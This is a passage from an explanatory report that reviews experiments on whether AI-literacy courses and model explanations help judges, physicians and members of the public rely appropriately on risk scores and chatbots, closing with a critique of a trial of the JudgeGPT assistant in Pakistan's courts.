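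The tutorials made people somewhat better at judging reviews but did not clearly change how they used the model's advice. Some participants also learned the patterns without understanding the reasons for them. One wrote, "I could not understand why words were chosen for the reason". Selbst and Barocas describe this problem, in which people can see a rule but cannot make sense of it. Similarly, a judge might learn from a risk score that a pending charge predicts a new arrest, and become better at predicting arrests, without learning when to distrust the score.

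### Learning by looking for the model's mistakes

He and colleagues used the same hotel reviews to teach people to be critical of the advice itself. Their 234 participants, also online workers, judged ten reviews using a text-classifying model that was right on eight of them. Next, 177 participants did a "debugging" exercise with eight more reviews. They looked at the words the model had highlighted, corrected the highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the advice was right. After each review they learned what they had missed. The other 57 participants, the control group, judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Everyone then judged another ten with the model's help.

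The exercise was meant to teach people that neither the advice nor the highlighted words are always reliable. This is evaluation knowledge, and concrete cases with immediate feedback seem like a good way to teach it. The table shows the averages for the people who did the exercise.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| RAIR (accepting correct advice) | 38% | 30% |
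| RSR (resisting wrong advice) | 64% | 61% |

They accepted less of the correct advice and became no better at resisting the wrong advice. They did worse than the wary trainees in the invented example, who gained something from their distrust. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's weaknesses early discouraged people from relying on it.

The evidence that the exercise did harm is weaker than it looks in the table. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant in one follow-up test, but changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the people who did the exercise and the control group. Participants may also have been tired by the last ten reviews, since the session took 51 minutes on average. There is firmer evidence that the exercise did not produce the improvement the researchers expected. They measured reliance straight after the exercise, not over the longer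 term.

The choice of examples may have contributed. Half of the advice in the exercise was wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task, so people who took the exercise as representative would have expected too many mistakes. Showing the good advice first might help. In the group that saw it first, 14 people reached high accuracy without following the model blindly, compared with 11 in the control group and 9 in each of the other two groups, but differences this small could easily be chance. Likewise, a training session for judges made up of notorious failures would be memorable but would give a false impression of how often the tool fails.

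### Practice with a failing aid

Aviation psychologists, who have studied automation bias since the 1990s, distinguish two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a pilot follows an automated instruction even though other instruments contradict it. In an omission error, a pilot overlooks a problem because the automation gave no warning. A judge makes the first kind of mistake if he detains someone based on a score when the file shows that its inputs are wrong. He makes the second if he misses a threat against a witness recorded in the police report because the score was low.

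In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues used a simulated flight task to test whether training prevents these mistakes. Participants who had learned about automation bias made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. The following year, in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, they reported a similar experiment with professional aircrews, in which the training had no effect. After a false engine-fire alarm, some crew members remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there. Professional pilots already know that automation can fail, so perhaps the training taught them little.

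Seeing an aid fail seems to work better than being warned that it might. For *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice, but this did not entirely protect them from following a false diagnosis.

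He and colleagues also let people experience a model's mistakes, with much less success. One difference is that the operators in the simulation could call up readings from the system and compare them with the diagnosis. Participants with a hotel review had only the review, so once they distrusted the advice they had to fall back on their own guess. If this difference explains the results, practice with a failing aid should help judges and lawyers with errors they can look up, such as a dropped charge that still counts towards Owen's score or a case a chatbot invented. It should help much less when the score is wrong about whether he will come to court, because they cannot look up the answer.

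In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Manzey's own experiment is evidence that training can reduce the problem, even if it cannot prevent it. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), a medical study by Hussain, Lam and colleagues, summarizes earlier work more cautiously, saying that training does not reliably eliminate the bias.

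### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It reports results for 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course taught use and evaluation knowledge: what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. It was much longer than any such course most judges will ever take.

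The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors were offered error-free recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who did not know the group assignments, scored the quality of the participants' diagnostic reasoning. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

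| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the faulty advice lowered scores only in the three cases where it appeared, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the doctors from the faulty advice. GPT-4o's age matters little here, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and were studying how doctors responded to them.

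It would be a mistake to conclude that the training failed. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course. In Akhtar's public registration of the trial (2025), training is a condition of taking part, and the protocol, Qazi, Ali and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives the aim as measuring how much automation bias physicians show when they use ChatGPT. Without an untrained group, nobody can say how untrained doctors would have done. To estimate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign doctors at random to the course or to no course, and then assign each group at random to faulty or error-free advice. The estimate would be:

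protection from training = loss among untrained doctors − loss among trained doctors

The trial measured the loss only among trained doctors, at 14 points, so the published results don't show whether the course helped. If untrained doctors would have lost 30 points, the course prevented more than half of the damage. If they would also have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 8, it made the doctors easier to mislead.

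The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. It compared good advice with partly faulty advice, so it cannot show whether doctors given the faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Short lessons about chatbots

A smaller 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, *Short-term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations*, did include an untaught group. They randomly assigned pupils in their last year of secondary school either to read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly, or to receive no text. The pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

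Overall, pupils accepted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but pupils who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. The pattern was the same as in the hotel reviews, though the model was newer and the lesson was of a different kind. A text that warns of errors gives readers a general reason for doubt, but it does not help them find the error in a particular solution, which requires being able to do the mathematics.

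A single text is a minimal form of teaching, and results from teenagers solving puzzles may not apply to lawyers working on briefs. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a more ambitious pilot, in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI and then practised diagnosis with a chatbot built into a web application.

A lawyer can check a citation against a database, but most of what lawyers and judges ask of language models has no such definite answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the output of these models can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. RAIR and RSR both assume that advice is either right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot summarises a bail motion accurately but leaves out that the defendant has a job. A judge who relies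 on the summary has accepted good information but missed a fact that could have changed her decision, so neither "followed" nor "rejected" describes what she did. Researchers who want to test a literacy course on realistic legal work will have to score such answers piece by piece, or judge the final decision, as the reviewers did in the trial of physicians.

Ibrahim and colleagues also stress that overreliance is a behavior, not an attitude. It can result from lack of time as easily as from too much trust, and an experiment that allows plenty of time for every question would not detect overreliance caused by time pressure.

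### Literacy and overconfidence

Some evidence from AI users now supports Dillon's warning that a little training could give judges a false sense of competence. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes, Steeven Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

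The problems resemble legal reasoning more than animal photographs do, so the result should worry anyone planning a course for lawyers. But the researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated their own abilities. In Suresh and colleagues' sample, many people with low test scores had called themselves experts. People who overrate their knowledge of AI will probably overrate their answers too, and that tendency alone could produce the correlation. The researchers also did not teach anyone about AI, so their results cannot show that a course would make people overconfident.

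Other work connects literacy with caution. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, because it seemed more magical to them. The two findings are compatible, because a person can be choosy about when to use a chatbot and still be too sure of the result. Since Tully and her colleagues studied willingness to use AI, their results do not show whether the more literate were choosy about the right things.

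Confidence can also rise when people see technical information without absorbing it. Hussain and colleagues gave 32 physicians the details of 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each patient, the physicians saw clinical trial results and a model's predictions, and could then read how the model's developers had trained and validated it. When the trial and the model pointed to different treatments, most physicians moved towards the one the model supported, often before reading anything about the model's quality. That was not necessarily wrong, since some of the patients would not have qualified for the trial. After reading about the validation, the physicians rated the model as more reliable, but few could describe how it had been validated. A judge who has been shown a tool's AUC in training could easily come to trust the tool more without understanding the figure.

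A proper test of Dillon's warning would measure both confidence and accuracy before and after a lesson. The study by He and colleagues came close, because participants estimated their own and the model's scores for each set of ten reviews. Before the debugging exercise, they thought they had got about 6.8 out of ten right with the model's help, and they had got 6.7. Afterwards they estimated 6.5 and had got 6.3. On average, then, the exercise did not make them overconfident. But they underestimated the model, believing both before and after the exercise that it had got about six right when it had got eight.

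## Experiments that show users how the model works

Instead of teaching judges in a course, a court could put the explanation on the screen. If Owen's report listed the points beside each fact, or stated what would change his score, the judge could see how the model works when she needed to. Researchers who test such displays measure comprehension (whether people can tell what the model does) or decisions (whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice), and a display can improve comprehension without improving decisions.

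### Visible weights and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both. They asked 1,250 online workers to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most had help from a linear regression model. The simpler version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a starting value. A longer version also used six other facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

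Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Four groups differed only in whether their model used two facts or eight, and in whether they could see its weights. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded prediction. After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment in a new set, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for ten ordinary apartments, from the version published in 2021.

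| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two facts, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight facts, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
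| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first column of figures measures comprehension, and the other two concern decisions. People who could see two weights were much better at guessing what the model would predict. People who could see eight did worse than those who could see none, perhaps because they had too much to take in. But those who understood the model best did not follow it any more closely, and their estimates were no more accurate. Participants did much better with a model than without one, however it was presented, and would have done better still by copying its predictions.

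Copying the model's prediction would have been a mistake for the last apartment, which the researchers had invented. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of space, the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who saw two weights put the price at $1.48 million on average, and those who saw eight put it at $1.38 million. When the weights were hidden, the averages were $1.36 million for the two-weight model and $1.25 million for the eight-weight model. So people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction. Those who saw two weights corrected it least, even though they were the best at predicting the model's answer.

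An invented apartment has no true price, so we cannot tell from this result alone whose estimate was best. But the test also included a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. People who saw the model's weights made larger errors on that apartment than people who did not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the opposite, and ran three more experiments to find out why. In the first, they divided the prices by ten and saw the same pattern among 750 new participants, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause. In the second, about 1,000 people estimated every price before learning that there was a model, and visible weights no longer did any harm. In the last, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights made no significant difference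 among those participants, but still did harm among those who saw no warning.

The researchers think that people who were busy reading the weights failed to notice the odd apartment. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, although nobody measured what participants were looking at. They had also suspected that people stuck to their own earlier guess about the model's prediction. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the last experiment left out the guessing step and the harm still appeared.

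A judge adding up Owen's points might similarly miss something strange in his file, such as a conviction from when he was ten. Two inexpensive precautions would be to have her write down her own view before she sees the score, and to have the software flag unusual cases. Neither requires knowing how the model works. However, the participants in these experiments were members of the public, not judges. They used one simple model, their only lesson was a short description of it in plain English, and the researchers did not retest them later.

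The weights were very useful to the researchers themselves, who saw how much the model added for a bathroom and used this to design an apartment that it would overprice. An expert witness could search a points table for weak spots in the same way, with days to do it and no decision to make. Mathematical knowledge may therefore help people who examine a tool in advance more than those who use it case by case.

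### Understanding and trust

Trust does not necessarily rise with understanding. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues had 199 people study a university admissions algorithm through different displays. Interactive displays let people change an applicant's details and see how the result changed, while others showed the algorithm's inner workings. Both improved comprehension, but the interactive displays improved it more and took longer to use. Neither the type of display nor how well people understood the algorithm affected how much they trusted it.

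This result is about comprehension and trust, not decisions. People's trust did not respond to what they learned about the tool. This is some reassurance that explanations don't make people trust a tool regardless of its quality, but it gives less reason to hope that people who understand a tool will trust it as much as it deserves.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists, who already know the mathematics, use two popular tools for explaining models. One is an implementation of generalized additive models, which let the user plot the contribution of each input separately. The other, SHAP, divides a single prediction into amounts credited to each input. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. In the 2021 version of the apartment paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh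 and colleagues summarise the study as finding that data scientists over-trust and misuse these tools.

People who know how models work in general can evidently still misread a particular chart about one. A SHAP chart might attribute part of Owen's score to his age, for instance, and a reader could easily take this to mean that his age makes him dangerous. The study had no comparison group of people without technical training, who might have done much worse, so mathematical knowledge may still help even though it was not enough. The participants were also checking data and models, not deciding what should happen to a person.

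In several experiments on decisions cited by Yacoby and colleagues, explanations also did not help people judge the quality of a model's advice. In some, explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, or did so despite misrepresenting how the model worked.

The broadest summary of such work is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI made worse decisions than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference. Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, and an average over so many different tasks could hide kinds of explanation that help.

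### Can people understand a fairness rule?

An explanation of a risk score may also have to cover whether the score treats groups equally. Computer scientists have several definitions of equal treatment, which can conflict. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 100 defendants each. In group A, 50 will miss court, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will miss court and 20% of those who will not.

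| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and will miss court | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but will appear | 10 | 16 |
| **Total flagged** | **40** | **28** |

The error rates are the same in both groups, so the tool satisfies a rule called equalized odds. It violates demographic parity, which requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, because it flags 40% of group A and 28% of group B. A defense lawyer for someone in group A and a prosecutor could each call the rule they favor "fairness", so a judge would need to know which rule each one meant.

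Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether members of the public understand such rules. They presented each one as a rule that a hiring manager had to follow, without mentioning algorithms. In a first survey, 147 people read an explanation of demographic parity and answered nine questions about it. One asked whether the rule always allows the manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants. (It does not, because the best applicants may not be spread evenly between women and men.)

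The average score was 6.2 out of nine, but seven of the questions had only two possible answers. Someone who guessed would expect to get 3.5 of those right, plus a little more from the two multiple-choice questions. People who could not explain the rule correctly in their own words scored 4.2, not far above guessing.

Some low scores may have come from people who understood the rule but chose not to apply it. Participants who said they had applied only the stated rule averaged 7.1, compared with 4.9 for those who said they had used their own ideas of what was right instead. A lesson for judges could have the same problem, since judges already have firm ideas about fairness.

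In a second survey, Saha and colleagues randomly assigned 349 people to read about one of four rules, this time with pictures. The hardest rule to understand compares false-negative rates, which in the hiring example means that qualified women and qualified men must be equally likely to be turned down. More educated participants understood the rules better. People with low comprehension scores tended to express less negative feelings about their rule.

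If this holds for courts, a lack of complaints from defendants would be poor evidence that they find a tool fair, because some may not have understood what it does. But the direction of cause is uncertain, and careless readers might both score badly and express no strong opinion. The surveys measured comprehension and opinions within about 15 minutes of people reading an explanation. They did not test decisions or whether anyone remembered the rule later.

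### A score without an explanation

Seeing how people use a score without an explanation helps show what an explanation might improve. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited members of the public online and analysed results from 554 of them. Each person read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released, and estimated the probability that each one had been rearrested or had missed court. Half of the experiment tested the effect of a risk score, which a randomly chosen group saw beside each profile. Everyone first took a tutorial and had to pass a test on it, so they had some use knowledge.

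The score came from a model that Green and Chen had built from the records of about 47,000 defendants. It used five facts, including age and prior convictions, and its AUC of 0.67 is typical of the instruments that courts use. Participants earned more money for better estimates, according to this formula:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% therefore earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. People do best under this formula if they report what they believe.

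| | Average reward | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

These results are about decisions, or at least the predictions on which decisions would rest. Seeing the score helped people, but fewer than a quarter of those who saw it did better than the score itself, and most would have done better to copy it.

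Participants also lacked the evaluation knowledge they needed to improve on the score. Those who were more confident tended to do worse. Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy and fairness had no detectable connection with how accurate or fair it had been on the 25 people they saw. Twenty-five cases are too few to reveal much about either, so a judge in their position could hardly do better without a validation study. Participants did have a fairly good sense of how much the score had influenced them.

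The most troubling result was a racial disparity in how people used the score. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without it, it raised their estimates by 0.68 of the gap for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also set their estimates above the score's prediction 30% of the time for Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

Green and Chen attribute part of this to double counting. Participants tended to estimate a higher risk than the model did for defendants with more arrests and convictions, although the model had already counted these, and Black defendants in the data had longer records on average. A judge would make the same mistake if she saw Owen's new-arrest score of 5 and then raised her estimate because of his pending charge, which already accounts for 3 of his 7 points.

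Mathematical knowledge might help with this mistake, because someone who knows which factors the score includes has a reason not to count them again. Green and Chen did not test this, because no participant saw how the model worked. Yacoby and colleagues list a later experiment by Green and Chen among those in which explanations did not help. The participants were also not judges, who have more experience but may be less willing to take a model's advice. A 20-minute task cannot show how people use a score after months of practice.

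### Eight judges and a list of hypotheticals

Yacoby and colleagues, including Green, did show judges how a model worked. They used counterfactual explanations, which state how an output would change if an input were different. Such explanations are popular with researchers because they involve no weights, and because people reason about what might have been all the time. In mathematical terms, the software looks for the record x′ that

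minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the defendant's actual record, f is the tool, y′ is a different recommendation, and d measures how much the two records differ. The PSA has only nine factors, so the researchers could try every possible record. They kept those that differed from the actual record by a single consistent change and led to a different recommendation.

For Owen, on New Jersey's matrix, the list would include these:

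| If this were different | Recommendation instead of the third level of monitoring |
|---|---|
| No pending charge | First level of monitoring |
| Aged 23 or older | Second level of monitoring |
| 14 days in jail, not ten | No release |

The list could help a judge who knew how to use it. If she doubts that four more days in jail would make a person more dangerous, she has reason to be wary of a recommendation that depends on them. If Owen turns 23 next week, she might treat him as already 23. If she thinks the pending charge is weak, she can see how much the recommendation depends on it.

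Yacoby and colleagues recruited eight sitting state judges, four from a state in the Mountain region and four from a state in the Southwest. They had been judges for between 3 and 26.5 years, and all worked in districts that used the PSA. In video interviews of about an hour, each judge worked through four or five cases while thinking aloud. The cases combined details from real cases in Iowa with invented names and dates. To reduce variation in the responses, the researchers included only male defendants charged with non-violent crimes. For each defendant, the judge read the PSA report and made a decision, then saw the counterfactual explanation and could revise the decision.

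All eight judges initially misread the explanations, even though they had just completed a tutorial and answered questions about how to read them. They mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant, and some updated their decisions as a result. One wanted to know what the additional pending charge was for. Several could not see how the recommendation for the same defendant could become both stricter and more lenient. The researchers point out that a judge who made this mistake in a real courtroom might jail someone because of a conviction that does not exist.

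When the interviewers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges returned to their original decisions. They did not use the explanations to consider how sensitive the tool was. One judge said they would be "even more firmly convinced I was right".

One judge did describe a use for them. If a single small change moved the recommendation by several levels, this judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask somebody to explain it. The judge could also imagine using the list at a hearing to decide which facts to ask the lawyers about. These uses were hypothetical and did not change any decisions in the study.

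After the first four interviews, the researchers suspected that they had not taught the judges enough. They gave the other four judges a live presentation, with examples, on what the explanations meant and how they might use them, and then had the judges explain the idea back. The judges could do this, but when they reached the cases, they too first mistook hypothetical changes for real ones and then ignored them. The coaching improved comprehension, at least during the lesson, but had no visible effect on decisions minutes later.

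### Was legal training the cause?

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that the judges struggled because of their legal training, not because they lacked knowledge of statistics or AI. Lawyers learn early on to apply the "but for" test, which means considering whether the victim would still have been injured if the defendant had not been careless. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the tool's score would have changed if the defendant's record had been different. A judge used to the first kind of reasoning could reasonably find the second irrelevant, because the person in court does not have that other record.

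The hypothesis fits what the judges said. It also explains why they could describe the explanations correctly and still not use them, which would be surprising if they had simply failed to follow the mathematics. But the study cannot separate it from several other explanations:

- The display may have been confusing. It showed a box of changes that made the recommendation stricter beside a box of changes that made it more lenient, and then asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision. Many people without legal training might assume that they should revise it because something had changed.
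- The judges had used the PSA for some time without explanations and may have had settled habits.
- They may have given the score little weight to begin with. Most said that they looked mainly at the charge and the individual risk factors. A judge who barely relies on a recommendation has little reason to care how easily it could have been different.

Judges may not know how much they rely on a score, or may prefer to play it down. Two of the judges who said they focused on the details of the case also described sometimes deferring to the recommendation, one of them when the scores were very high or very low.

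To test the hypothesis, researchers could give the same explanations to people who use the PSA but never went to law school, such as pretrial officers. If legal training is the cause, these users should do better than judges. Researchers could also reword the explanation to be plainly about the tool, such as "This tool would recommend release for a man with the same record who had spent four fewer days in jail." If judges used that version, the original wording would be a more likely cause than their profession.

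All eight judges interviewed at first misread explanations that the designers considered intuitive, which is enough to establish that experienced judges can do so. If half of all judges would read these explanations correctly at first, the chance that all eight would misread them is 1 in 256. But if 31% would read them correctly, the chance is still about 5%, so the study cannot rule out that a sizeable minority would understand. These figures also assume a random sample, but the researchers approached some judges directly and found others through referrals.

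The evidence on coaching is weaker, since only four judges received it. Even if half of all coached judges would go on to use the explanations, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of these four did. The coaching was also short, and longer practice might have worked better. Because the cases were hypothetical, the interviews cannot show what the judges would do with a real defendant or whether their decisions were right.

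Two remarks from the interviews suggest that judges would benefit from learning how the tool works. One judge saw a young defendant with no criminal record and a new-arrest score of 2, and objected that the tool must be counting the current charge as new criminal activity. The likely reason for the score was the man's age, which is worth two points, as a quick look at the points table would have shown.

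Another judge believed that the people who introduced the PSA had asked judges to defer to it. One of the researchers had attended the training, where the instructors said that judges kept full discretion but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. A test of use knowledge after the session could have caught this misunderstanding by asking judges when they may depart from a recommendation.

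The judge who saw a possible use for the explanations would rather have asked the software about one specific change than read a list of changes. This resembles the interactive display in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, which improved comprehension more than the other displays did. A judge who types in "no pending charge" knows the change is hypothetical because she made it up. Yacoby and colleagues recommend studying this kind of display, but did not test whether it would lead to different decisions.

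## Field trials of training given to sitting judges and officials

In Yacoby and colleagues' interviews, the eight judges decided invented cases and had at most a short lesson. Researchers in Pakistan and the United States have studied longer courses for sitting judges and officials, and tracked what participants did at work afterwards.

### An AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,559 judges from 118 districts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and the average participant decided about 115 cases a month. Only a quarter of participants said they were familiar with language models before the study.

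The researchers and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software chooses search terms, looks through 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, and adds the ten best-matching passages to the question before the model answers. Footnotes link the answer to these passages so that the judge can check them. This design makes invented cases less likely. However, the search matches keywords, so it can miss a ruling that uses different words, and the model can still misread a passage or rely on its training data instead.

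The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, received access to JudgeGPT and a targeted course on using it. The second, with 180, received access and a general course on technology and law. The third, with 182, received only the general course. The academy asked for the first group to be this large because many judges wanted the tool.

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, held on Zoom in the evenings. Judges learned what language models can and cannot do, and saw examples of helpful and problematic answers. They practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and repeatedly had to check its answers against the sources. The lecturers recommended the tool for improving and summarising text and warned against asking it open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is more likely and harder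 to spot. The course also included quizzes, five home assignments that required using AI, and a final project on using AI in legal work.

The general course had the same number of lectures and assignments. It covered legal research websites, an overview of machine learning and the biases of AI. Its final project was on legal research. It did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, taught both courses.

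The targeted course therefore taught use knowledge, with some evaluation knowledge. The general course was closer to a typical introduction to AI, with a little about how models work and no practice on the tool. Every group had some teaching, including a lecture on legal ethics and technology, so the trial cannot show how trained judges compare with judges who have had no course.

### Who used the tool, and for what

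The judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT much more. The table shows the estimated averages per judge, compared with the group that had no access.

| Group | Judges | When they took the course | Added logins | Added prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and targeted course | 1,197 | Spring 2024, autumn 2024 or spring 2025 | 56 | 212 |
| Access and general course | 180 | Spring 2025 | 10 | 25 |
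| General course only | 182 | Spring 2025 | – | – |

These totals may exaggerate the difference, because four in five judges in the first group got access in 2024, months before anyone in the second. Counting from the week each judge got access is fairer. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken the targeted course had logged in nearly 60 times and written more than 200 prompts. Those who had taken the general course had logged in about 20 times and written fewer than 50 prompts.

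The groups may also have differed from the start. According to *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), an update to the trial's registration, 980 judges had signed up by February 2024, and another 205 volunteered after hearing about the tool. The researchers then planned to give everyone the JudgeGPT course and use the last judges in the queue as a control group. In the 2026 paper, 979 judges took the course in 2024, almost the same number as had first signed up. The 580 who started in 2025 were therefore probably later arrivals, who may have been less keen or had more access to other chatbots.

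The best comparison is among those 580, of whom 218 took the targeted course and the rest the general one. Mehmood and colleagues do not give separate login counts for the 218, but they report a survey held about three months after the courses. Compared with judges without access, the share who said they often used generative AI was about 8 percentage points higher among the 218 and about 7 points higher among judges who had access and took the general course. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the first wave of 2024, the corresponding figure for the targeted course was 21 points. It is still plausible that the targeted course increased use, but the evidence is weaker than the totals in the table suggest.

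More than half of the judges without JudgeGPT said they often used generative AI, and detection software classified about 15% of the text in their opinions as AI-generated.

The researchers also used a language model to sort the judges' conversations by task. Open-ended legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit, made up about 40% of the average judge's conversations. Improving a text made up 17% and writing a new one 15%. Judges who had taken the targeted course had evidently absorbed its advice about which tasks were risky, since they used a larger share of their conversations to improve or summarise text and a smaller share to ask open-ended questions.

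However, a smaller share of open-ended questions can still mean more risky questions in total. Over the same number of weeks, judges who took the targeted course wrote about four times as many prompts as those who took the general course. They would have asked fewer open-ended questions only if their share was less than a quarter of the other group's. If their share was anywhere near the 40% average, which comes mostly from their own prompts, that is impossible because the other group's share would have to exceed 100%. They probably asked more open-ended questions than before, and whether this did any harm depends on how many of the answers they checked.

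In about 18% of the average judge's conversations, the judge gave JudgeGPT a substantial part of the job, for instance by asking whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail. Judges who had taken the targeted course were more likely to decide the content themselves and ask JudgeGPT only to write it up. This habit is sensible, but a prompt does not show how the judge reached the decision. The comparison also covers only judges who used the tool, and the course affected which judges used it.

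### The extra cases

Mehmood and colleagues used official records from 2021 to 2024 to see whether the courts became more productive. They tested whether the number of resolved cases rose more in districts where a larger share of judges had taken the targeted course in spring 2024. They estimate that courts in the median district, where about 20% of judges had taken the course, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the district average.

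This result does not separate the effect of the course from that of the tool. In 2024, every judge with access to JudgeGPT was in the targeted-course group. The judges in the two general-course groups started in February 2025, after the court records end. According to one appendix, the groups overlapped in time, but the paper's timetable has nobody in a general course before 2025. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training, but the trial has no court records that could confirm this.

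The 6.3% is itself uncertain, because the researchers randomised judges and not districts. A district's share of trained judges is the product of two fractions:

share trained = (signed up / all judges) × (selected for the first course / signed up)

The share of a district's judges selected for training depended on how many signed up and what fraction of those were selected, and only the selection was random. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, eight sign up and four are selected, so the share is 20%. In the other, two sign up and one is selected, so the share is 5%. The difference comes entirely from how many judges were interested, and courts where many judges volunteer for evening lectures may be improving for other reasons. The researchers found no significant relationship between the share and earlier characteristics of the districts, such as caseload. They also controlled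 for the number of judges and vacancies, but not for how many judges had signed up.

Pakistan's district courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024, a rise of 50%. The analysis removes any increase that was the same in every district. But if closures rose somewhat more in districts with many volunteers for other reasons, the difference would look like an effect of JudgeGPT.

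The estimate also implies a surprisingly large effect per judge. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, an increase of a third. Over the first 40 weeks, the average trained judge wrote about 22 prompts a month. Each prompt would have to produce nearly two additional resolved cases, although many prompts were only requests for better grammar. Trained judges might have passed on drafts or tips to colleagues, but another cause for part of the increase is more likely.

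The summary statistics also give the share of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. A share cannot exceed 1, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The estimate held up in several checks, including leaving out one region at a time, but those checks would not correct a mistake in the variable or remove a difference between keen and less keen districts.

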